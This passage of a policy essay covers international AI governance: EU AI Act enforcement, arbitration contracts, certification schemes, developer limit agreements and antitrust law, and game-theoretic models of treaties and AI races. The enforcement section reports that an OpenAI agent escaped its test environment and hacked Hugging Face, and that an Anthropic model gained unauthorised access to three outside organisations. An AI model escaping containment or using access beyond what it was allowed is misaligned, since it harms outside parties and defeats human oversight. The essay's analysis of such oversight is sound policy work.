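The Act's duties are quite general, so the EU had independent experts write a code of practice that explains how to meet them. The code was published on July 10, 2025 and has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The last chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk.

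The Commission lists 21 full signatories to the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. None of the leading Chinese developers is on the list. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. The company called the code's copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

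A company that declines the code keeps all its legal duties, because they come from the Act. Under Article 53, a provider that stays outside the code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". Meta therefore has to meet the same requirements as Google, and xAI has to find its own way to meet those on transparency and copyright. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says signatories may withdraw at any time. A company that did so would be in Meta's position.

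Signing gives a company an easier way to prove compliance. For signatories, the Commission mostly checks whether they are following the code. It expects other companies to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code's, and may send them more requests for information and for access to their models. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That seems too strong, since Meta has not signed, but the code is less voluntary than the pledges companies made in Seoul, which a company can decline without having to prove anything.

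### The Commission's powers

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Its AI Office began enforcement on August 2, 2026, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes increasingly intrusive powers. The office can demand documents, then evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, with access to source code if necessary.

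The Commission can then require changes. Under *Article 93* in the European Commission's text, it may ask a provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers its own commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding without a new law or treaty.

*Article 101* in the European Commission's text allows the Commission to fine a provider that refuses these requests up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If it saw a one-in-five chance of paying the maximum, the expected penalty would be €120 million. The fine alone would not deter it from a breach worth more than that, though losing the European market could cost it much more.

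The company can challenge a fine at the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. A foreign developer would then be a party before an international court whose jurisdiction its own government had never accepted. This already happens in competition cases. The Commission fined Google €2.4 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the court upheld the fine seven years later, in 2024, which is a long time compared with the life of an AI model.

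### Enforcement and delay since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

The first hard case concerns two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. According to Uuk (2026), in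 *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked for more information in November, including the number of incidents, where in the EU they had effects and what the companies had changed afterwards.

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told reporters that this exclusion covers the companies' testing. It does not cover testing "in real world conditions", so the Commission might argue that an agent loose on the internet had left the laboratory. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and an escape is an accident. The Commission would have a better case if the agent ran on a model that was already on sale in Europe.

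A similar gap exists for models that a developer never sells. According to the Act's preamble, a provider does not place a model on the market if it uses the model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could keep its most capable model for its own research and argue that the Act does not apply to it. A limit on training, like the one in the example treaty, would cover that model.

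The AI Office is also small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A report by the Swiss think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. An open letter that Uuk describes asks the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, because the strictest duties depend largely on what developers declare about themselves.

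The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed parts of the Act. It moved the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. It did not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, although providers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

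In late November 2026 the Commission was still gathering information. A slow start would not be unusual. The Commission opened an investigation of the social network X in December 2023 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and fined the company €120 million two years later. The case also shows that a home government that cannot stop the EU from fining its companies can still retaliate against Europe. Within weeks of the fine, the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the law, and four campaigners from entering the country.

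The effect of a fine also depends on what the company could lose in Europe. In 2022 the French privacy regulator fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company with no office in the EU, €20 million for collecting photographs of people's faces without consent. The regulator added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had not shown that it was complying. Other European regulators also fined Clearview, with little apparent effect. Meta and Google, which earn billions in Europe, are much easier to reach than a Chinese developer whose models Europeans download for free.

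### Contracts with arbitration

A company can also accept a binding duty by signing a contract with someone who is able and motivated to sue. The best-known example came after the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Western clothing brands had relied for years on voluntary codes and private inspections, and inspectors had visited factories in the building without reporting that it was unsafe.

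Within weeks, dozens of brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international trade union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. More than 200 brands eventually joined, covering about 1,600 factories. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published the results. The brands promised to make their suppliers carry out repairs, to help them afford the work, and to stop buying from those that refused. If a committee of brands and unions could not settle a dispute, either side could take it to binding arbitration.

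The unions used this clause against two brands in 2016. They alleged that the brands had neither required suppliers to make repairs by the deadlines nor agreed to prices that let suppliers pay for the repairs. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague administered both cases and kept the brands' names secret. In 2017 the arbitrators rejected the brands' argument that the claims were inadmissible. One brand settled in December 2017 on confidential terms. The other settled the next month for $2.3 million, of which $2 million went towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a union fund for workers.

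Both cases settled before the arbitrators ruled on whether either brand had broken the agreement, and they do not prove that arbitration made all 200 brands comply. Public inspection reports and the threat of losing orders probably did more to get factories repaired. But the cases made two companies negotiate over promises they might otherwise have ignored.

An arbitration award can be easier to enforce against a company than an ICJ judgment is against a state. More than 170 countries, including the United States and China, have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce foreign awards, with few exceptions. If a developer lost an arbitration in The Hague, the winner could ask a California court to seize its assets, and the developer's government could not block this at the Security Council.

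A similar contract for AI might commit developers to outside testing and a fixed payment for each missed test. Finding the other party to the contract is harder. The unions represented the workers at risk, and had lawyers and a reason to sue. With frontier AI, almost everyone is at risk, so a developer could sign with a large customer, an insurer or a safety organisation, but the customer might prefer a cheaper model to a lawsuit. The pledges companies made in Seoul had no counterparty with a right to sue.

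Companies can also choose a weaker contract. Walmart, Gap and other North American retailers refused to join the Accord, partly because of the legal liability, and founded their own safety programme. It funded inspections and repairs but gave unions no comparable right to take brands to arbitration. The Accord also depended on the host government. After a Bangladeshi court ordered the Accord's office to close, its backers agreed to transfer the inspections to a new local council, which took over in 2020.

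### Certification in exchange for liability protection

Brands joined the Accord under intense public pressure after a disaster. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, proposed a reward instead in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license private bodies to write safety and security standards for AI. A developer could choose to have one of these bodies certify it and audit it every year. In exchange, it would be protected from lawsuits over harm that others caused by misusing its models.

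If a model helped a criminal attack a hospital, the hospital could sue an uncertified developer. If the developer were certified, the hospital could sue only the criminal, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private certifying body could withdraw the certificate of a developer that broke the standards, and the government could withdraw the licence of a certifying body that ignored violations.

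Developers have more reason to join the more they fear being sued. For example, a developer would join if it expected misuse lawsuits to cost it $500 million over ten years and certification to cost $100 million. If courts rarely held developers responsible for what their users did, it might expect to save only $20 million on lawsuits, and it would not join. Ball's scheme would therefore work best alongside fairly strict liability law, which developers tend to oppose.

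Developers would also choose their own certifier, so the private bodies might compete by being lenient. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities. Ball's answer is that a lenient body could lose its licence, but this again relies on a government agency that knows enough to spot bad audits. Victims of misuse would lose a possible source of compensation as well.

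Across borders, the protection extends only as far as the courts that recognise it. An American certificate would not stop a German hospital from suing in Germany. Several countries could agree to recognise each other's certificates, which would make the reward larger and give a developer a reason to follow a common standard even if its home government had never endorsed it. (Other proposals would certify whole jurisdictions instead of companies.)

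### Limits that developers agree among themselves

Developers could also agree to limit each other without involving governments. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before exceeding each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

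OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers meaning better prediction. If a model assigns probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … , *p*ₙ to the words that actually come next, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). A model that gives each correct word a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives 0.125 has a perplexity of 8. The measure is precise, and outsiders could check it at little expense using text that the developers had never seen.

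Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. That can make a model much better at, say, breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while building the kind of system the limit was meant to restrict.

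Competition law is a further obstacle. The US Sherman Act prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and a joint promise not to build better products looks much like such an agreement. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The EU also treats agreements to limit technology as possible cartels. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. That agreement made products worse for the public, whereas an AI limit might make them safer, but a company would take a risk by relying on that difference.

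On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The case may be weak, because American courts normally want evidence of an actual agreement, not just similar statements. A signed version of OpenAI's proposal would provide that evidence.

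Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would make it legally safer to share test results, but it might not be enough to protect an agreement to stop building better models, which is closer to what competition law was written to prevent.

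In the United States, section 708 of the Defense Production Act might help. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence purposes, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. The defence would not protect companies from European regulators. A law imposing the limit would reduce the antitrust risk further, because each company would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with its competitors. But developers would then depend on a government again.

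Even a lawful agreement would bind only the companies that signed it. Unless they wrote penalties into a contract, they would enforce it mainly by threatening to resume development if one of them cheated. If a Chinese developer that had not signed were about to overtake them, each would have a strong reason to leave the agreement.

### Moving, withholding and publishing weights

A company that wants to avoid a rule can move its work to another country, keep its product out of the market where the rule applies, or publish its model's weights (the numbers that contain what the model has learned). How well each option works depends on the kind of rule.

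| Method of reaching the company | If it moves the work abroad | If it keeps the product out of the market | If it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| National law under a treaty | Usually escapes | Still bound | Faces a penalty if release is illegal |
| Rulings through national courts | Escapes if it has no assets in a member state | Still bound while it operates there | Courts can award damages |
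| EU AI Act | Still bound while it supplies the EU | Escapes | Still bound if the model has systemic risk |
| Contract with arbitration | Still bound | Still bound, unless the contract covers only that market | Bound only if the contract covers release |
| Certification | May need a certificate that the new country recognises | Has less need of protection there | Depends on the certifier's standards |
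| Agreement among developers | Still bound | Still bound | Bound only if the agreement covers release |

A deep-sea mining company has already turned to another country to come under different rules. The Metals Company, based in Canada, explored for minerals under contracts with the International Seabed Authority, a body created by the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Nauru and Tonga, both parties to the convention, sponsored the company. In April 2025, while the authority was still negotiating rules for mining, the company applied for permission to mine from the United States, which is not a party.

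A treaty can make it harder for companies to avoid its rules by moving abroad. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention must apply their criminal laws against chemical weapons to their own nationals in other countries. An AI treaty with the same rule would cover engineers who went abroad to train a prohibited model. It would not cover foreign engineers whom a company hired there, unless the treaty also held the parent company responsible for its subsidiaries.

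A developer can respond to regulation by withholding a product, as Meta did in the EU. In July 2024 it said it would not release its next models that could handle images as well as text there, and blamed unpredictable regulation. The licence for Llama 3.2, which followed in September, gave companies and individuals based in the EU no right to use those models directly. A rule with this result reduces the risk to Europeans from the withheld products, but it does not stop a model in California from attacking a European hospital.

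A developer could avoid national law by moving its training to a non-party state, but if member states also made market access depend on compliance, it would have to give up its customers there too. Doing both would be much more expensive than doing either alone. Neither measure would work well against a developer that was already in a non-party state and sold little to members.

Rules are harder to enforce on open-weight models because a release is irreversible. The Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, so a provider cannot avoid the strictest rules by giving its model away. The Commission could also order the provider to withdraw the model. But anyone who had already downloaded it could keep running it, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the Commission would have no list of who they were.

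A provider that releases a model's weights publicly might exclude the EU in its licence, as Meta did. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a European business that builds such a model into its own product and sells it counts as the model's provider. The legal duty then falls on a company that did not train the model and may know little about how it was trained. A rule for dangerous models therefore has to take effect before the weights are public, when there is not yet a product on the market to regulate.

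## Why a state or developer would stay outside

A rule that takes effect before a model's release depends mostly on whether the developer's home government joins. That government might stay outside even if it thinks AI is dangerous, because it benefits from other states' restraint whether or not it restrains its own developers. Economists who studied environmental treaties in the 1990s worked out how much this free-riding limits what states can agree on.

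### The standard model of a voluntary treaty

Barrett (1994) and Carraro and Siniscalco, in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* (1993), asked what kind of treaty could last without an outside enforcer. Such a treaty must be self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers to keep it, given what the others do. This requires both internal stability, which means that no member would gain by leaving, and external stability, which means that no outsider would gain by joining.

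Suppose ten identical states could each restrain their AI development. A state that does so loses 5 and makes the world safer by an amount worth 2 to each of the ten, including itself. No state would restrain itself alone, because it would lose 5 and gain only 2. But the members of a treaty decide together. If *k* members restrain themselves, each has a net gain of 2*k* − 5, which is positive only if there are at least three of them. Each outsider gains 2*k* and loses nothing.

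| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, because restraint isn't worthwhile | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 10 | 15 | No outsiders | 18 |

The treaty with three members is stable. If one left, the other two would lose 1 each by carrying on, so they would stop, and the state that left would get 0 instead of 1. An outsider's payoff would fall from 6 to 3 if it joined. With four members, any member could get 6 instead of 3 by leaving, because the other three would carry on. All ten states would be much better off in a treaty that included everyone, but each would then be tempted to leave. The stable treaty produces a total gain of 45 out of a possible 150.

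A threat by all ten states to stop if any one of them leaves would not be credible. If states believed it, leaving would be worth 0 and none would leave. But if one left anyway, the other nine would get 13 each by continuing and nothing by stopping, so they would probably meet and decide to continue. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) makes this the central constraint on treaties. Governments can always renegotiate, so a threat works only if the states that have to carry it out would not be better off dropping it.

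### Why the treaty is small when cooperation is worth most

If a state's restraint costs it *c* and gives every state *d*, the number of members in a stable treaty is the smallest whole number greater than *c*/*d*. In the example, *c*/*d* is 5/2, so the treaty has three members. If restraint were worth 4 to each state instead of 2, the stable treaty would have only two members and would achieve 20% of the possible gain instead of 30%. If restraint were worth only 0.6, the treaty would have nine members and achieve 90% of the possible gain, but the possible gain would be only 1 per state.

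Most states can safely stay outside an agreement when restraint is very valuable, because a few will practise it whatever the others do. If restraint is barely worthwhile, almost every state has to take part, since each departure threatens to end it. Wide membership may therefore be a sign that a treaty requires little or achieves little.

In this model, outsiders always do better than members. If states decided one after another, the first seven would refuse and the last three would have to join. That gives a government a reason to refuse early and publicly, in the hope that others will act without it.

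Barrett's model produces a small treaty even though it assumes that members always keep their promises, so a court that punished every breach would not add any members to the three in the example. Barrett also argued that a treaty that deters states from leaving will deter them from cheating, since the worst a cheat can do is behave like an outsider. This argument fits AI less well because it assumes that everyone can see what everyone else does. A government that secretly trained a prohibited model might benefit from years of restraint by the others, which it would lose by leaving openly.

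The ten states are also identical, which real states aren't. Treaties among unequal states can be much larger, especially when the states that gain the most from cooperation also give up the least by restraining themselves. Frontier AI looks more like the opposite case, because the United States and China have a lot to gain from safety but would also give up the most.

### A race between two states

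Cooperation should be easier with only two important players. In Barrett's model, two states can always sustain cooperation if both gain from it, because neither can leave the work to the other. Suppose each state would lose 5 by restraining itself, but its restraint would give both states 3. If both took part, each would gain 6 and lose 5, leaving it with 1. If either left, the other would lose 2 by continuing alone, so it would stop too, and both would get nothing.

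A state may benefit greatly from leaving an agreement first if building very powerful AI before anyone else would give it a permanent advantage before others could respond. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race of this kind between *n* teams. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

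In the model, a successful project is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards its rivals. At *e* = 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster. Cutting safety slightly makes a team more likely to win, but also makes its AI more likely to fail if it does win. If nobody knows how capable any team is, these effects balance at a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams and *μ* is how much capability matters relative to safety in winning the race. If *μ*/(*en*) is 1 or more, teams choose full safety.

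With *μ* = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If enmity between two teams fell to 0.5, both would choose full safety. An extra competitor outside an agreement can therefore make everyone less safe, and better relations between rivals can improve safety as much as a technical rule can.

The model also shows why an agreement to be safe is fragile. If the two hostile teams both kept to full safety, each would have an expected payoff of 0.5, twice what it gets in the race. But if one of them quietly cut its safety to 0.8, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to 68% and its payoff to about 0.54, while the honest team's payoff would fall to 0.32. The gain from cheating is small, but it takes only a small cut in safety, and an inspector might find it hard to tell a safety level of 0.8 from one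 of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing a rival's capability can make a race more dangerous. In their two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds if both teams know each other's capability, because teams that know they are close cut more corners. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* shows that revealing capabilities can also make a race less dangerous, if the competitors discover that they are far apart.

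### When a leader or a laggard would join

Aarne and Petrie, whose proposal for secure processors on AI chips would let states check each other's computing, also worked out when a state should want such an agreement. They set the value of cooperating at 1. The other terms are:

- *U*(*W*), the value of winning the race and avoiding catastrophe
- *P*(doom), the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe for both sides
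- *P*(*W* | *D*), the chance that a state wins the race if it defects, or, when it is deciding whether to join, if it stays out

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. A state prefers the agreement if

*U*(*W*) × (1 − *P*(doom)) × *P*(*W* | *D*) < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for the value of winning and 10% for the chance of catastrophe. With these values, two evenly matched states would both join, because racing would be worth only 0.675 to each (1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5). If one state had an 80% chance of winning, racing would be worth 1.08 to it and it would stay out, while the other state would get 0.27 from racing and be keen to join.

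Even this leader might join under some plausible values, as the paper argues, but not under the values it suggests. The leader would join only if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above about 17%, or valued winning at less than about 1.39. The table shows how likely catastrophe must seem before a state prefers the agreement.

| Value of winning | State with a 50% chance of winning | 80% chance | 90% chance |
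|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Joins at any risk | 17% | 26% |
| 2 | Joins at any risk above zero | 38% | 44% |
| 3 | 33% | 58% | 63% |

A state certain to win would join only if the chance of catastrophe was above 1 − 1/*U*(*W*), or a third when winning is worth 1.5. (Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as 1/*U*(*W*), which does not follow from their condition.)

The laggard could also offer the leader a concession to join. In the 80% case, the leader needs an agreement worth just over 1.08 instead of 1, while the laggard gains 0.73 from an agreement. China could, for example, accept a smaller share of the permitted compute. The leader would probably want the concession in advance, because its bargaining power would shrink once it stopped racing.

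Assuming that losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe makes the agreement look more attractive than it is. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most governments would rather lose. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, racing would be worth about 1.13 to the leader and 0.49 to the laggard, so both would want better terms from the agreement.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic about leading states. In its model, two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause and prioritise safety. If both think that losing control would be terrible enough, both pause. If both fear losing the race more, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level. In between, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. The leader may also pause while the laggard races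 because it sees a chance to overtake.

The two models give different results for leaders mainly because restraint has different consequences in each. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a leader gives up the prize by joining, whereas in Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader that is far enough ahead can pause and still win. A treaty that preserved the leader's advantage would therefore be easier for the United States to accept, but China would have less reason to sign it. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. It is hard to say whether officials in Washington would consider that comfortable or fragile.

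### How much depends on beliefs

In all these models, a state's choice can change with its estimate of the risk, which nobody can measure directly. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, cited by Aarne and Petrie, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. A leader that accepted the 5% estimate and had an 80% chance of winning would stay out. But the respondents were estimating the overall risk, and an uncontrolled race would presumably be more dangerous. Roussel and colleagues note that between 38% and 51% of the researchers put the chance of such outcomes at 10% or more.

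Governments have accepted intrusive rules when they thought the danger was high. Finke cites President Kennedy's reported estimate that the Cuban Missile Crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war, and suggests that such beliefs explain why states later agreed to nuclear inspections. A one-in-three estimate for AI would be enough to persuade the 80% leader to join if winning was worth 1.5, but not if it was worth 2.

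Roussel and colleagues cite open letters and opinion polls to argue that concern about AI is rising. In one poll, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. This is only indirect evidence about governments, whose leaders weigh the risk against rivalry with other states. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he did so in early October 2026, about a week after Xi's visit to Washington. The following month he spoke more favourably of guardrails.

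### What developers gain by staying outside

A developer's most obvious motive for avoiding a rule is speed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that it is faster and easier to develop human-level AI without regard for safety than with it. If a mandatory test delayed a model by two months, a competitor that skipped the test could release first and win over customers who would be slow to switch back. The test also costs money, though probably little compared with training a frontier model. The cost and the paperwork matter more for a smaller company.

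Another reason to stay outside is secrecy, because inspections could expose a company's models and code. *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) reports that companies refused early access to the first government AI safety institutes because the technology represented huge investments. Developers may also object to the rule itself, as Meta did when it refused to sign the EU's code of practice.

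Fear of rivals abroad strengthens the reasons to stay outside, because it lets a company present its own interest as the national interest. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a slowdown but accepts part of the argument about rivals, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI might leave it to authoritarian powers.

An experiment suggests that people take more risks when they fear falling behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and more immediate reward, but a growing risk, capped at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Participants' attitudes to risk did not fully explain their choices, which also depended on what their opponent did and on early habits. Participants who chose unsafe development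 bore the risk themselves, whereas much of the harm from an AI accident would fall on other people, so a real developer might have even less reason for caution.

### What developers gain by joining

A rule that also binds competitors removes much of the disadvantage of restraint. If every developer has to spend two months on testing, none falls behind the others by doing so. This may be why, in September 2026, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported Amodei's call to slow down, although none of their companies had wanted to slow down alone. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation.

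In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine whether companies could avoid a dangerous race without government help. In their model, two firms choose how fast to improve their AI while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Once the better AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, the only stable pattern is that the leader waits until either safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last, so a firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

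In their model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues reached a seemingly contradictory finding about information, but in a model where teams choose a safety level once and can't respond to what they later see. Firms and governments in a lasting agreement can respond, so openness probably helps a treaty more than that older model implies.

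A developer might also join for protection from lawsuits, which Dean Ball's certification scheme offers, or to win customers' trust. Banks and hospitals might prefer to buy from a company that outsiders had tested, though this helps only if they can tell a serious test from a lenient one.

Some critics suspect that calls for a slowdown are self-interested. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for one, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A cap could protect the leading companies from those behind them. It could still reduce risk even if its supporters profit from it, but their stake in it is a good reason not to let them write the rule, because they might set the limit just above what they have already built.

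When Trump rejected cooperation with China in October, he also announced a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six major American technology companies. The accord may reassure each company about the other five, but not about Chinese developers.

### The case against AI safety treaties

McBride and Thierer argue that the United States should not sign any binding limits on AI. They say that countries with different values cannot agree on what "safe" means, and that rivals would never allow the access to models, data and code that monitoring requires. Nuclear weapons need rare materials that inspectors can track, whereas the resources needed to train advanced AI are becoming easier to obtain. They also argue that nations cheat when they feel threatened, so American restraint would give China time to catch up or move ahead. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026)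 makes a similar objection to Amodei's proposal.

The objection about values is strong against a treaty that requires AI to be "fair" or "aligned", but weaker against a limit on compute, which governments could apply without agreeing on what either word means. The objection about access is more serious, because methods for checking a data centre without exposing its secrets are still mostly theoretical, and a cautious government could reasonably refuse to rely on them yet. Cheaper training is a problem for any treaty because it increases the number of states that could stay outside and still train significant AI systems.

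McBride and Thierer wrote in January 2025 that international AI agreements would never bind illiberal nations. China has since agreed to talks with the United States but not to a binding limit, so their prediction remains untested.

The main reply is that the sceptics consider the harm from losing the race but overlook the harm from winning it with an AI that nobody can control. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) starts from the usual picture, in which each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. It argues that this picture overestimates the benefits of winning and ignores how one state's racing pushes the other to race. Roussel and colleagues likewise treat loss of control as a harm to both states, whichever builds the system. If they are right, the United States would gain from a slowdown that also slowed China, even if it never trusted China's motives.

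This reply does not show that a treaty would work. In the ten-state example, the outsiders also benefit from safety but still refuse to contribute to it. Shared risk gives the United States and China a better reason to join than most states have, because neither can expect the other to make AI safe alone. But a state would have to be fairly pessimistic about the technology to think this risk outweighs the benefit of a large lead, and the sceptics are not that pessimistic.

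Smaller states would have less reason to join than the two leading powers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects working towards human-level AI in 37 countries. If the two leading powers agreed to slow down, a country with one ambitious developer could get most of the added safety without signing, while its developer tried to catch up. That country might add little to the danger at first, but if the least careful project can cause a disaster for everyone, the treaty would eventually have to include it too.

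## How a treaty can make staying outside costly

In the ten-state example, only three states restrain their AI development, because each of the other seven does better by leaving restraint to them. A treaty can change this by penalising outsiders. Suppose a state that restrains its development still loses 5 and provides a benefit of 2 to each of the ten states, but every member now also imposes a loss of 0.7 on every outsider, for instance by refusing to sell it chips.

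| Members so far | What the next state gets if it joins | What it gets if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 5 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 9 | 7.8 |
| 9 | 15 | 11.7 |

A state that joins gives up 5 and gets back 2 from its own restraint, a net loss of 3, so it joins once the penalties for staying out add up to more than 3. Four members can impose only 2.8, so with three or four members the next state stays out. Five members can impose 3.5, so the sixth state joins, and the rest follow because each new member adds to the penalty. Once all ten are in, a state that left would get 11.7 instead of 15.

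### Minimum participation clauses

The treaty now has two stable sizes, three and ten, and it could get stuck at three. A minimum participation clause can prevent this. If the treaty takes effect only once six states have ratified it, a state that ratifies early has no duties until five others have done the same. The state that completes the six gets 7 instead of nothing, and every later state also gains by joining. Ratifying is therefore never a mistake, whatever the others do. (Five would be a riskier threshold, because a member of a five-state treaty could get 5.2 instead of 5 by leaving.)

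Without penalties, the same clause would bring in at most six states, because a seventh would get 12 by staying outside and only 9 by joining. Any of the six could also get 10 by leaving if the other five carried on, which they probably would, because each would get 5 by doing so.

An AI treaty's entry into force should not depend only on how many states join, because six small states could bring it into force without covering a single frontier developer. The treaty could name states that must join, but each of them could then block it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force 30 years later, because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

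### The cost of imposing penalties

Penalties also hurt the states that impose them, which is the main thing the example leaves out. A country that refuses to sell chips loses the sales. Suppose each member loses 0.2 for every outsider it penalises. The sixth state would then get 6.5 by staying out but only 6.2 by joining, because it would have to help penalise the remaining four. The treaty would need six members before it grew by itself, and the clause would have to require seven.

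Each member would also prefer to let the others impose the penalties, so outsiders might not believe the threat. Barrett (2008) notes in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe. The best penalty is therefore one that members would want to impose anyway.

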